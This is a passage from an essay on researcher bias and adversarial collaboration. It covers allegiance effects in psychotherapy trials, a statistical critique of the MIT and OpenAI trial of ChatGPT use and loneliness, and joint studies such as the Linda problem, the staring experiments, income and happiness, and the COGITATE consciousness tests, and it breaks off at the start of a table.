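Researchers use the same therapists for both treatments, as in all of Falkenström's trials, so that a gifted therapist raises the results of both. But the therapists may believe in only one of the treatments. In one trauma trial, every therapist came from cognitive behavioural therapy, and the researchers admitted asking them to use "methods they judged as noneffective". Only one of the 39 trials measured therapists' preferences. Five others tried to recruit therapists with balanced views, and 26 did not mention the subject.

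Across these trials, each extra point of researcher allegiance on a scale from 0 to 3 went with an advantage about 0.10 standard deviations larger (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15). This association was absent from the six trials that tried to control for therapists' preferences, but the researchers in all six had no detectable preference of their own. With no allegiance to predict the results, Falkenström and colleagues could not run the test they had planned, so their data do not show whether such controls work.

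Falkenström and colleagues prefer a design in which separate, equally experienced teams each deliver the therapy they believe in. They also suggest asking every therapist beforehand which treatment they expect to do better.

A chatbot study has an advantage because one program can deliver both conditions, without a person who has a professional stake in either. Preferences can still enter through the people who write the prompts, show participants how to use the program and run any human comparison group.

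Dose is simpler to check. Of the 39 trials, 33 (about 85%) gave the same amount of each treatment. The other six all gave more of the treatment that the researchers favoured. Six trials are not many, but without bias they should have split more evenly. Unequal training was harder to detect because about two-thirds of the trials did not report how much training the therapists had in each treatment.

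In chatbot research, the dose is measured in minutes of use. A short trial with light use gives harm little chance to appear, particularly if the suspected harm is the gradual loss of friends. A trial that requires hours of conversation every day may cause loneliness simply by taking up evenings that people would otherwise spend with others.

### Outcomes, analysis and headline

A trial that measures many outcomes can support many different conclusions. Leichsenring and colleagues examine a trial that compared cognitive therapy with supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. Training for cognitive therapy consisted of three two-day workshops, while training for supportive therapy consisted of ten hours of role-play. The treatments did not differ significantly on the primary outcome. The trial's researchers also tested 13 secondary measures at three time points. Six of these 39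 tests significantly favoured cognitive therapy, and the researchers emphasised its advantages in their conclusion.

If the therapies were equally good, about two of 39 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, on average one in each direction. Six in the same direction is more than that, but all the measures came from the same patients, so chance findings would tend to cluster. A reader can't tell from these results whether cognitive therapy was better. If the researchers had favoured supportive therapy, they could have led with the primary outcome and reported a tie.

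Preferences can also affect the choice of statistical test. Leichsenring and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that compared psychotherapy with antidepressant drugs. The reviewers expected drugs to do worse in trials with a placebo group, where patients cannot be sure that they are taking the real drug. A direct comparison of trials with and without a placebo found no significant difference (p = 0.15). The reviewers then analysed the two kinds of trial separately, found a significant effect of 0.13 in one and a non-significant 0.02 in the other, and concluded that the placebo mattered, although the direct comparison had not supported this. Researchers studying a chatbot would make the same mistake if they found significant harm among heavy users but no significant harm among light users, and treated that as proof that the two groups differed.

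Leichsenring and colleagues list 13 biases altogether. Eight arise within a study:

- the preferences of researchers, therapists and supervisors (three separate biases);
- weak versions of a treatment;
- statistical analyses that ignore differences between therapists;
- too much emphasis on small differences;
- flexible designs with many outcomes;
- small samples.

The other five concern reviewers, journal editors, the failure to publish unwelcome results, and the studies that meta-analysts wrongly include or leave out. Leichsenring and colleagues found almost no research on the preferences of reviewers and editors. The failure to publish has a measurable effect. One analysis of antidepressant trials found an average effect size of 0.37 in published studies and 0.15 in unpublished ones.

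### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, about two and a half hours over the study, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence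 on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

OpenAI said the trial was designed to give causal insights into how "specific platform features" and types of usage might affect users. A company that chooses its chatbot's voice can use the answers directly. Many readers, however, wanted to know whether chatbots make people lonelier, which the trial could not test because all nine conditions included a chatbot.

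Two other features of the trial limit its results. The team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, presumably because people can't report dependence on something they haven't used. Any dependence that developed during that week was therefore counted in the baseline. About 61% of the people who enrolled did not finish, and random assignment guarantees similar groups only if the analysis includes everyone assigned. If one version of the chatbot drove away its loneliest users, the people who remained would make it look better than it was.

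### Two versions of the results

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that the advantage shrank at high levels of use. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence, and that heavier daily use was associated with worse scores on all four outcomes. The discussion began by noting that participants were less lonely on average after the study, but that extended daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes" such as reduced socialising.

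The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. The team detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions, but people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes regardless of condition.

One regression table in the first version may help explain the change. It lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom normally equal the number of rows of data minus the number of quantities the model estimates, so they cannot exceed the number of observations. Five rows for each of the 981 participants would make 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives 4,896. If each person's final score entered the analysis five times, the software would have treated 981 people as nearly 5,000. The standard errors would then have been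 too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five, and many chance differences would have appeared significant. This is only a possible explanation, because the team may also have changed other parts of the analysis.

Voice and topic could still make a difference, even though the trial found no significant effects. With about 327 people using each way of communicating, a simple comparison of two of them has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores would lower that detectable difference to about 0.13 if starting and final scores correlated at 0.8. The trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.05.

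### What the critics objected to

Two months after the first version appeared, a group of researchers published a critique. They called the trial well designed and timely but argued that its results did not support claims of harm. Some of them had earlier argued that fears about screen use often went beyond the evidence, and they warned against another moral panic. They declared no financial conflicts of interest. They also cautioned that a lack of clear evidence of harm does not establish safety, and that vulnerable people might respond differently.

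Their strongest objection is that reverse causation could explain the link between heavy use and worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues randomised voice and topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. An event during the study could also have caused both the heavy use and the worse outcomes. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and finished the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped. The preregistered questions covered voice and topic, not time spent, so the result that attracted the most attention was also exploratory.

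The objection is correct, and it also applies to the revised version. The data are compatible with chatbots making people lonelier, lonely people using chatbots more, or both, so the objection does not show that heavy use is harmless.

The critics also argued that such short conversations were unlikely to increase loneliness or create dependence. Participants averaged little more than the five minutes a day that the team had asked for, so the trial provides almost no evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. But if five minutes a day is too little to cause harm, it may also be too little to relieve loneliness, yet the critics accepted the average fall in loneliness as the study's main finding.

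They also thought the effects were too small to matter in practice. The largest interaction in one of the analyses was 0.05, which they converted into a correlation of about 0.05. The conversion requires both variables to be in standard deviation units. If a researcher enters use in minutes, a coefficient of 0.05 is the change for each additional minute, and the change over many minutes can be large. As the earlier example of severe loneliness showed, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations can also be negligible for one person and still matter across 100 million users. The two sides had not agreed on a smallest effect of interest, so neither could show that the other was wrong.

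### Would change scores have helped?

Fang and colleagues predicted each participant's final score from the starting score, the time spent with the chatbot and other variables. The critics argued that the researchers should have analysed the change between the two scores. They gave the example of a very lonely participant whose score falls from 32 to 22 on a scale from 8 to 32, and argued that analysing final scores could make this person's chatbot use look harmful.

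The algebra does not support this. Let Y1 be loneliness at the start, Y2 loneliness at the end and U the time spent with the chatbot. Leaving out random error and the other variables, the model is:

Y2 = a + bY1 + cU

The number c is the estimated difference in final loneliness for each extra unit of use, among people who started out equally lonely. Subtracting Y1 from both sides turns the outcome into a change score:

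Y2 − Y1 = a + (b − 1)Y1 + cU

The coefficient of Y1 is now b − 1, but c is the same. As long as the model includes the starting score, analysing change gives the same estimate for chatbot use as analysing final scores.

In the critics' own example, b is 0.877. Suppose the average participant starts and finishes at 18. Someone who starts at 32 is 14 points above average, so the model predicts a final score of 18 + 0.877 × 14, or about 30. If they finish at 22, they have done about eight points better than predicted. If they also used the chatbot heavily, their case counts as evidence that heavy use helps.

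The critics are nevertheless right that differences in starting loneliness could remain, because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly and adjusting for a score removes only part of the real difference between people. Suppose that 80% of the variance in starting scores reflects real differences in loneliness, that loneliness correlates at 0.3 with use, and that chatbots have no effect. In the regression, people who use the chatbot one standard deviation more would still appear about 0.06 standard deviations lonelier at the end. This spurious effect is about as large as the interaction that the critics considered too small to matter.

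Analysing change without including the starting score can give a different answer. It would correctly find no effect in this example, where people's true loneliness stays constant. But suppose that some participants joined during an unusually bad week, used the chatbot a lot and then recovered as they would have done anyway. Their scores would fall, and a researcher using this method would wrongly attribute the fall to the chatbot. To choose between the two methods, a researcher would need to know why people used the chatbot more, which the scores alone do not show.

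### The average fall in loneliness

The critics rejected the claim of harm and proposed concluding instead that participants were less lonely at the end, especially after using the engaging voice. The claim about the engaging voice relied on comparing conditions, and the revised version found no significant effect of condition. The average fall in loneliness comes from comparing the same people before and after, with no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

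Loneliness could have fallen for several other reasons:

- people may have volunteered when they felt unusually lonely and then returned to their normal level;
- those who became lonelier may have been more likely to drop out;
- participants may have expected to feel better, or may have answered differently once they knew the questions;
- the month itself may have been better, for example because of the season or a holiday.

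Without a control group, the fall in loneliness is no stronger evidence that chatbots help than the association with heavy use is evidence that they harm. The critics applied a strict causal standard to that association but not to the average improvement.

They argued that a waiting list would be an unsuitable control because it could not separate the effect of talking to a chatbot at all from the effect of talking about personal matters. They preferred the non-personal conversations as a kind of placebo, and objected that the analysis used the open-ended ones as its reference group. The choice of reference group makes little difference, since subtracting one coefficient from another gives the comparison between personal and non-personal conversations. Non-personal conversations are a good comparator for testing whether personal topics matter, but the researchers would need a group without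 a chatbot to test whether chatbots make people more or less lonely.

### Design choices that would have prevented the dispute

Most of this dispute concerns two things the trial did not randomise: whether people had a chatbot and how much they used it. These omissions need not reflect bias, since Fang and colleagues wanted to compare features, and nine chatbot conditions were a sensible way to do that. But the design left two uncontrolled results, one that harm proponents could cite and one that harm skeptics could cite.

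The team could have answered both questions with the same number of participants. It might have assigned about 327 people to each of three groups: one with no chatbot and some other daily activity, one using a chatbot for five minutes a day, and one using it for half an hour a day. Without adjusting for starting scores, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between any two groups. If loneliness fell by 0.10 in the five-minute group and by 0.08 in the group without a chatbot, only 0.02 of the improvement could be due to the chatbot. People would not follow the instructions perfectly, so the main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, including anyone who drops out but still answers the final questionnaire.

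Adding the new groups would mean learning less about voices and topics. Dividing 981 people among nine conditions leaves 109 in each, enough to detect a difference between any two conditions only if it is about 0.38 standard deviations or more, so the team would have to drop some of the old groups. The group without a chatbot couldn't be used to measure dependence on one, so for that outcome the team would have to compare five minutes of use with half an hour.

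The team could have settled some of the remaining arguments by writing down its decisions before the data arrived. It could have named a primary outcome, preregistered how it would analyse time spent and set a smallest effect of interest. It could also have agreed which results would justify a headline about harm and which would justify one about relief.

Even if a trial randomly assigned how long participants talk to a chatbot, someone who believes chatbots cause harm could object that only people who seek out hours of conversation are at risk. Those people may differ from participants who talk for half an hour because a researcher asked them to. To test this objection, researchers could recruit people who already use chatbots heavily and randomly assign half of them a daily limit.

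## Joint studies by opposing researchers: designs and results

The critics of the MIT and OpenAI trial raised their objections when it was too late to add a control group. Adversarial collaboration moves such objections to the planning stage, but few researchers have tried it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists only 17 published examples from a systematic search that began in spring 2022.

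### Goal setting and the way researchers gave instructions

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Latham argued that taking part made no substantial difference to commitment or performance, while Erez argued that it did. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, both had earlier studies to support them. They agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, with a third researcher, Edwin Locke, as mediator. Each began by systematically reviewing the other's studies.

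*Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) reports four experiments. The team traced the conflict between Latham's and Erez's earlier results mainly to how each had assigned goals to participants. Erez had told participants their goal in a few words, while Latham had also given a reason for it, which the team called "tell and sell". People who received a reason did about as well as people who had helped to choose their goal, but people who received only a curt order did worse. Both sets of earlier results were therefore sound, but the two laboratories had used "assigned goal" to mean different things.

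Two laboratories could easily repeat this mistake with chatbots. One might simply tell participants to use the program for five minutes a day, while the other explains that many people find it helpful to talk through their day. If their results conflict, the teams should exchange scripts, system prompts and recordings of briefing sessions before concluding that they disagree about chatbots.

They could then test the suspected cause by randomising it. Half of the participants would get a chatbot and half some other daily activity, and within each half, researchers would give a brief introduction to some people and an encouraging one to the rest. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

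interaction = (chatbot − control, encouraging introduction) − (chatbot − control, brief introduction)

Suppose chatbots lower loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations after an encouraging introduction and raise it by 0.05 after a brief one. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is −0.15. A trial needs about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between two groups, but about 5,600 for the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size. The interaction estimate combines four smaller groups, so its standard error is twice as large at the same total sample size.

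### The Linda problem

When Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), they believed they were introducing a new method. After Locke wrote to them, the journal published an *Erratum* (2001) that credited the earlier work on goal setting. The three researchers' collaboration ended with the two sides still disagreeing.

The dispute concerned an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B:

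P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky thought people judged by resemblance, since Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a typical one.

Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the effect. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If participants estimate the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" by adding the two groups together, they are not making a mistake when their estimate exceeds the number of bank tellers. Hertwig tested this in Munich with three groups of 30 students, who made estimates about 1,000 women like Linda. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". The clearer wording seemed to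 have removed the effect.

Kahneman objected that "who are" gave too strong a hint. The two sides agreed on the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", for which Kahneman predicted a conjunction effect and Hertwig predicted none. Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, arbitrated and collected the data. Each participant saw only one version of the description, so nobody could compare versions and notice the logical trap. The team also used a story about a rebellious craftsman called James, and asked how many people like him were Republicans, artists or both.

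In the first experiment, each group had about 108 students, who also estimated one unrelated "filler" category, such as high school teachers. The parties had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig proposed removing the filler, and Kahneman proposed using five fillers and asking people to rank all the categories before estimating. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 people. An asterisk marks an estimate significantly higher than the one for the unlikely category alone (bank tellers or Republicans).

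| Story and experiment | Unlikely category alone | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, first experiment (one filler) | 24.6 | 39.9* | 40.2* |
| Linda, Hertwig's experiment (no filler) | 21.4 | 30.4* | 21.8 |
| Linda, Kahneman's experiment (five fillers) | 14.3 | 26.4* | 22.8* |
| James, first experiment (one filler) | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| James, Hertwig's experiment (no filler) | 19.8 | 42.7* | 20.0 |
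| James, Kahneman's experiment (five fillers) | 12.7 | 22.9* | 21.4* |

In the first experiment, the results supported Kahneman's prediction for Linda but not for James. Both he and Hertwig had also expected the wording "who are" to remove the effect, but it did not, and students estimated 34.6 "bank tellers who are feminists". After that, each man's own experiment gave the result he had predicted, so if they had worked separately, each could have published a clear success. Neither had cheated, and an arbiter had collected the data. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said that theorists' bias "enters at the design stage", because they choose experiments that they intuitively expect to support their view.

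Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted the combined results differently. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the conjunction effect appear or disappear by choosing the right fillers. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation refuted by the first and third experiments, and suggested that a question without any filler encourages people to think carefully about the wording. Both agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, a point neither had emphasised at the start.

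The design makes it hard to choose between the competing explanations because the participants changed along with the number of fillers. The first experiment used Ohio State students completing a take-home questionnaire for course credit, the second used Ohio State students paid a dollar, and the third used volunteers in a Berkeley classroom. Mellers could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning students from a single group to no filler, one or five. Harm proponents and harm skeptics would face the same problem if they tested different versions of a chatbot one after the other, with different participants. It would be better to randomly assign participants to the versions within one trial.

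Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,032 online participants and a preregistered plan in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They used no fillers, the condition in which Hertwig's prediction had succeeded. For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, compared with 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and" and 19.6 for the conjunction worded with "and are". Both wordings produced a conjunction effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference between them was −0.03 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.14). For James, neither wording produced a conjunction effect.

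Kahneman and Hertwig had each tried to explain why "and are" gave different results without a filler, but the difference did not appear in the larger sample. The original result was not necessarily a fluke, because American online workers in the 2010s or later may not answer like Ohio State students around 2000. Still, the two sides built rival theories on a pattern that nobody had yet replicated. A joint team with money for only one more study would do better to replicate a surprising result before debating how to explain it.

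### The sense of being stared at

Richard Wiseman, a skeptic about psychic powers, and Marilyn Schlitz, who thinks there is evidence for them, had both tested whether people can sense an unseen gaze. Schlitz had found an effect and Wiseman had not. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes how they tried to find out why by running the same procedure in the same laboratory.

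Wiseman and Schlitz did the first study in October 1995 at Wiseman's university in England. Each participant sat alone with electrodes on two fingers that measured arousal through the skin's electrical activity. Wiseman or Schlitz sat in a room about 20 metres away, with the participant visible on a video screen. Each session had 32 periods of 30 seconds. The experimenter paid attention to the participant in half of these periods and looked away in the other half, in random order. Each experimenter tested 16 people, and both kept copies of all the data, which made it harder for either to alter the data later.

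Schlitz's participants were more aroused when Schlitz was staring at them (p = 0.04), while Wiseman's showed no significant difference (p = 0.64). But the direct comparison between the two groups gave p = 0.17, so the study did not establish that the result depended on who ran the session. The reported test statistic implies a gap of about 0.49 standard deviations between the groups, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.2, which is consistent with either no experimenter effect or a very large one. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation reliably would have taken about 64 participants per experimenter.

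Another weakness was that participants were not randomly assigned to experimenters. Most went to whichever experimenter was free, and the two experimenters sometimes decided in advance who would test a friend or colleague. Schlitz's participants reported somewhat more belief in psychic powers than Wiseman's (p = 0.07). Schlitz's welcome may have encouraged belief, since participants filled in the belief questionnaire after meeting their experimenter, or the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment would have made the second explanation much less likely.

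The second study took place at Schlitz's institute in California, with 35 participants for each researcher. Wiseman again found no effect. Schlitz again found a significant effect, with a p value of 0.05 according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Richard Wiseman*. Roe (2016) notes in *Experimenter as Participant* that this effect went in the opposite direction from the first, with Schlitz's participants less aroused while Schlitz stared at them, though summaries often present the result as a replication. If the researchers had predicted the direction they found in the first study, the second would have counted against that prediction, and averaging the two would have left very little effect.

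For the third study, Schlitz and Wiseman separated two jobs that a single experimenter had previously done, greeting the participant and staring, which gave four combinations of greeter and starer. This design was better because it could have shown whether Schlitz's manner with people or staring mattered. They tested 100 people and found no effect in any combination. *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006) suggests that something about the new study might have disrupted a real psychic effect, or that the earlier results might have been due to chance or an undetected flaw. Roe reports that both researchers also felt less motivated by then, but adds that the improved methods could explain the disappearance of the effect equally well.

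Chance or a flaw is a much more likely explanation, since nobody knows how a gaze could travel down a one-way video link, and the best of the three studies found no effect. The series is a useful warning because two honest opponents with identical equipment produced what looked like a repeated experimenter effect, which disappeared only in a third, larger study. A funder who had stopped after the second study would have been left with a misleading result.

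The two experimenters used the same equipment but may also have treated participants differently. The first two papers described what the experimenters did alike, but there was very little evidence about how each behaved with participants, so Watt (2005) interviewed them both about it. In a chatbot trial, the experimenter's counterpart is the research assistant who explains the program, answers questions and telephones people who stop using it. The simplest precaution is to have staff from both sides do this work and to assign participants to them at random, so that the team can check whether results differ between the two sets of staff.

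### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration recruited no new participants. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, had found in a large American survey that everyday happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year*, collected about 1.7 million reports from more than 33,000 employed Americans, who were prompted by phone at random moments to report how they felt. Average happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income and did not level off.

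Killingsworth and Kahneman then re-analysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers again as the neutral party, and published the result as *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023). They started from a difference in measurement. The older survey had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt happiness or had smiled a lot. Most people said yes, so the answers identified unhappy people but could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy, a problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. Kahneman and Deaton might therefore have found that *unhappiness* stops falling above a certain income, and described it as a plateau in happiness.

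If so, Killingsworth's data should contain a plateau among the least happy people. The team ranked people by happiness within each income level and compared the same rank across levels. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people in the middle it rose steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

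A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the average concealed this. Suppose that, below $100,000, every doubling of income goes with one extra point of happiness for everybody. Above $100,000, the least happy fifth gain nothing, the middle three-fifths still gain one point and the happiest fifth gain two. The average gain above $100,000 is:

(1/5 × 0) + (3/5 × 1) + (1/5 × 2) = 1 point

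The slope of average happiness against income is the same above $100,000 as below it, so a graph of the average is a straight line, and a researcher who looks only at the average will report that the relationship is the same at every income. Both original studies missed that the shape of the happiness distribution changes with income. The re-analysis did not address whether money causes happiness, since nobody had assigned incomes at random.

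An average could hide harm caused by chatbots in the same way. If 90% of users became less lonely by 0.05 standard deviations and 10% became lonelier by 0.45, the average change would be zero. A trial could accurately report no average effect on loneliness even though 10 million of every 100 million users would be substantially lonelier. Harm skeptics who cite the average and harm proponents who cite clinical cases could be describing the same population.

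To look for this, researchers can compare the loneliest tenth of the chatbot group with the loneliest tenth of the control group, as well as comparing averages. In a randomised trial, a difference between these tenths shows that chatbots changed the distribution of loneliness. It does not show which people they affected, because the loneliest people at the end may not be those who started out loneliest. To find that out, researchers have to define a vulnerable group by something they measured at the beginning.

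Researchers also need to choose the subgroup in advance. If chatbots had no effect and a team tested 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. By testing enough subgroups, researchers could always find one that seemed to be harmed or one that seemed to benefit, whichever supported their view. Killingsworth and Kahneman had a specific reason to look at the least happy people before they did so, and each could object if the other started looking elsewhere.

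### Allegiance-controlled reviews and trials

Psychotherapy researchers' version of this method is the allegiance-controlled study, in which supporters of each treatment share the decisions that could favour one of them. In a review, they jointly decide which trials to include, how to rate their quality and how to analyse them. In a trial, they also agree on what counts as a fair version of each treatment, and each side trains and supervises the therapists who deliver its own treatment. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely for studies that only measure allegiance and adjust for it statistically, an adjustment that can remove a treatment's real advantage along with the bias.

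In *Psychodynamic Therapy: As Efficacious as Other Empirically Supported Treatments?* (2017), Steinert, Munder and colleagues combined 23 randomised trials with 2,751 patients to address a dispute over whether psychodynamic therapy works as well as treatments with established evidence, mainly cognitive behavioural therapy. The team included both Falk Leichsenring, a prominent advocate of psychodynamic therapy, and Jürgen Hoyer, a cognitive behavioural researcher.

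The researchers used an equivalence test with a negligible range of −0.25 to 0.25 standard deviations. Two treatments count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside this range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

| Time | Difference (negative favours the rival therapy) | 90% interval | Inside ±0.25? |
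|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | −0.153 | −0.227 to −0.079 | Yes |
| Follow-up | −0.049 | −0.137 to 0.038 | Yes |

Steinert and colleagues concluded that psychodynamic therapy was equivalent. But the confidence interval for the end of treatment also excludes zero, so patients in psychodynamic therapy did slightly worse at that point. Both statements are correct, but the finding of equivalence depends on the margin. With a margin of ±0.20, the therapies would have failed the equivalence test at the end of treatment and passed it at follow-up.

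A margin that suits a choice between two therapies may be far too wide for a product with 100 million users. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.15 would add about 940,000 cases of severe loneliness. If a joint chatbot team copied the ±0.25 margin, it could classify that increase as no meaningful effect. Skeptics and proponents would have to argue about the margin in terms of people affected, before either side knew which answer the margin would favour.

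Sharing the decisions did not remove every source of allegiance. Leichsenring and another member of the team had earlier published a well-known meta-analysis in favour of long-term psychodynamic therapy, so the two camps were not evenly matched. The review also inherited any bias in the 23 original trials. If the researchers in those trials had trained the therapists better in one therapy than in the other, balance among the reviewers could not correct for it. Dragioti and colleagues found that allegiance inflates results by 0.15, which is about the size of the difference at the end of treatment in this review.

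A trial can control for allegiance by including proponents of both therapies as researchers. Leichsenring, Salzer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Psychodynamic Therapy and Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder*, a trial for people with a severe fear of social situations. They randomly assigned 495 patients to one of the two therapies or to a waiting list, and the assessors did not know which patients had received which treatment. Remission meant that patients had largely recovered, and response meant that they had clearly improved.

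| Group | Patients | Remission | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 209 | 36% | 60% |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 207 | 26% | 52% |
| Waiting list | 79 | 9% | 15% |

Cognitive behavioural therapy did significantly better on remission but not on response. Leichsenring, the first author, favoured the other therapy, yet the paper concluded that the significant differences favoured cognitive behavioural therapy, so the result is hard to attribute to his allegiance. The difference disappeared over the next two years of follow-up. A chatbot trial that stops after four weeks could be misleading in the same way, whichever side is ahead at that point.

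### Joint studies of technology and mental health

None of the 17 publications that Isch and colleagues list concerns technology and mental health. The topics include regret, loss aversion, prejudice, memory and consciousness. The closest to technology is a study of whether prompts to think about accuracy work equally well on people with different politics. Isch and colleagues used the phrase "adversarial collaboration" in their main search, so they could easily have missed joint work under another name. They also began the search months before ChatGPT was released, so they could hardly have found a study of chatbots.

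Researchers who disagree about media effects have tended to debate together rather than run experiments together. Konijn and Ferguson, who disagreed about violent video games, set out their positions together in *She Said/He Said: A Peaceful Debate on Video Game Violence* (2015), but collected no new data. Capraro and colleagues (2025) asked more than a hundred experts to judge a list of claims about social media, smartphones and teenagers' mental health, and published the results as a consensus statement. Such a statement can show where experts agree, but it cannot settle a dispute about causes if the existing studies are ambiguous. Experts who chose not to take part may also have held different views.

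Christopher Ferguson, who has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations, doubts they will become common. In Clark and Ferguson's exchange *Adversarial Collaborations*, he says they work best between people who like each other and do not mind being wrong, but in many fields opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other's work. Moral stakes make collaboration harder, since few people want to help an opponent whose success might lead to a harmful policy. Both obstacles are present in the argument over chatbots, where one side fears for children's safety and the other fears another panic.

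No well-known adversarial collaboration on AI and loneliness, dependence or delusions has been completed or announced. University scientists and OpenAI staff worked together on the trial by Fang and colleagues, but they did not design it as a test between researchers with opposing predictions.

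## What joint studies settle and what they leave open

No known experiment has randomly assigned scientific disputes to either joint studies or ordinary research, so nobody can say how much difference joint studies make. The evidence comes from participants' opinions, two long collaborations and a large test of a related practice, having experts criticise a study before it begins.

### What participants think of the method

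Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 joint projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but a majority rated the finished study above their other work and nobody rated it lower. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

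No survey respondent said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent should have changed their views more. If joint studies often produced a clear winner, many of these adversaries should have lost. Perhaps the studies mostly ended in draws, the losers did not answer the survey, or the losers did not think they had lost. An arbiter of several projects supported the first explanation, saying that both sides had perhaps been "exaggerating beforehand", but the survey cannot rule out the other two.

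Isch and colleagues also wrote to the members of a project that had broken down, whose two sides had published separate papers. Nobody who had started a joint study without finishing it replied. The 27 people who said they would repeat the experience were 93% of those who answered but only 31% of those contacted, so the figure for everyone contacted could be anywhere from 31% to 98%. Even that range leaves out people whose collaborations collapsed before anyone else heard of them. The survey cannot show how many joint studies fail after they start, which a funder would want to know.

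The survey has an allegiance problem of its own. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, two of its three authors, co-founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which promotes the method. The team also had to code free-text answers, and a preference can easily influence that coding. Isch and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased and suggest questioning researchers before and after a collaboration instead of relying on their memories.

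### COGITATE and the theories of consciousness

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes COGITATE, a test of two theories of consciousness, as the largest adversarial collaboration so far. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) hold that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and they expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process.

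*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment. The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head (MEG) in 102, and with electrodes already implanted inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients. Before anyone saw the data, supporters of both theories helped write the predictions, set the criteria for passing and decide what each possible outcome would mean.

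| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
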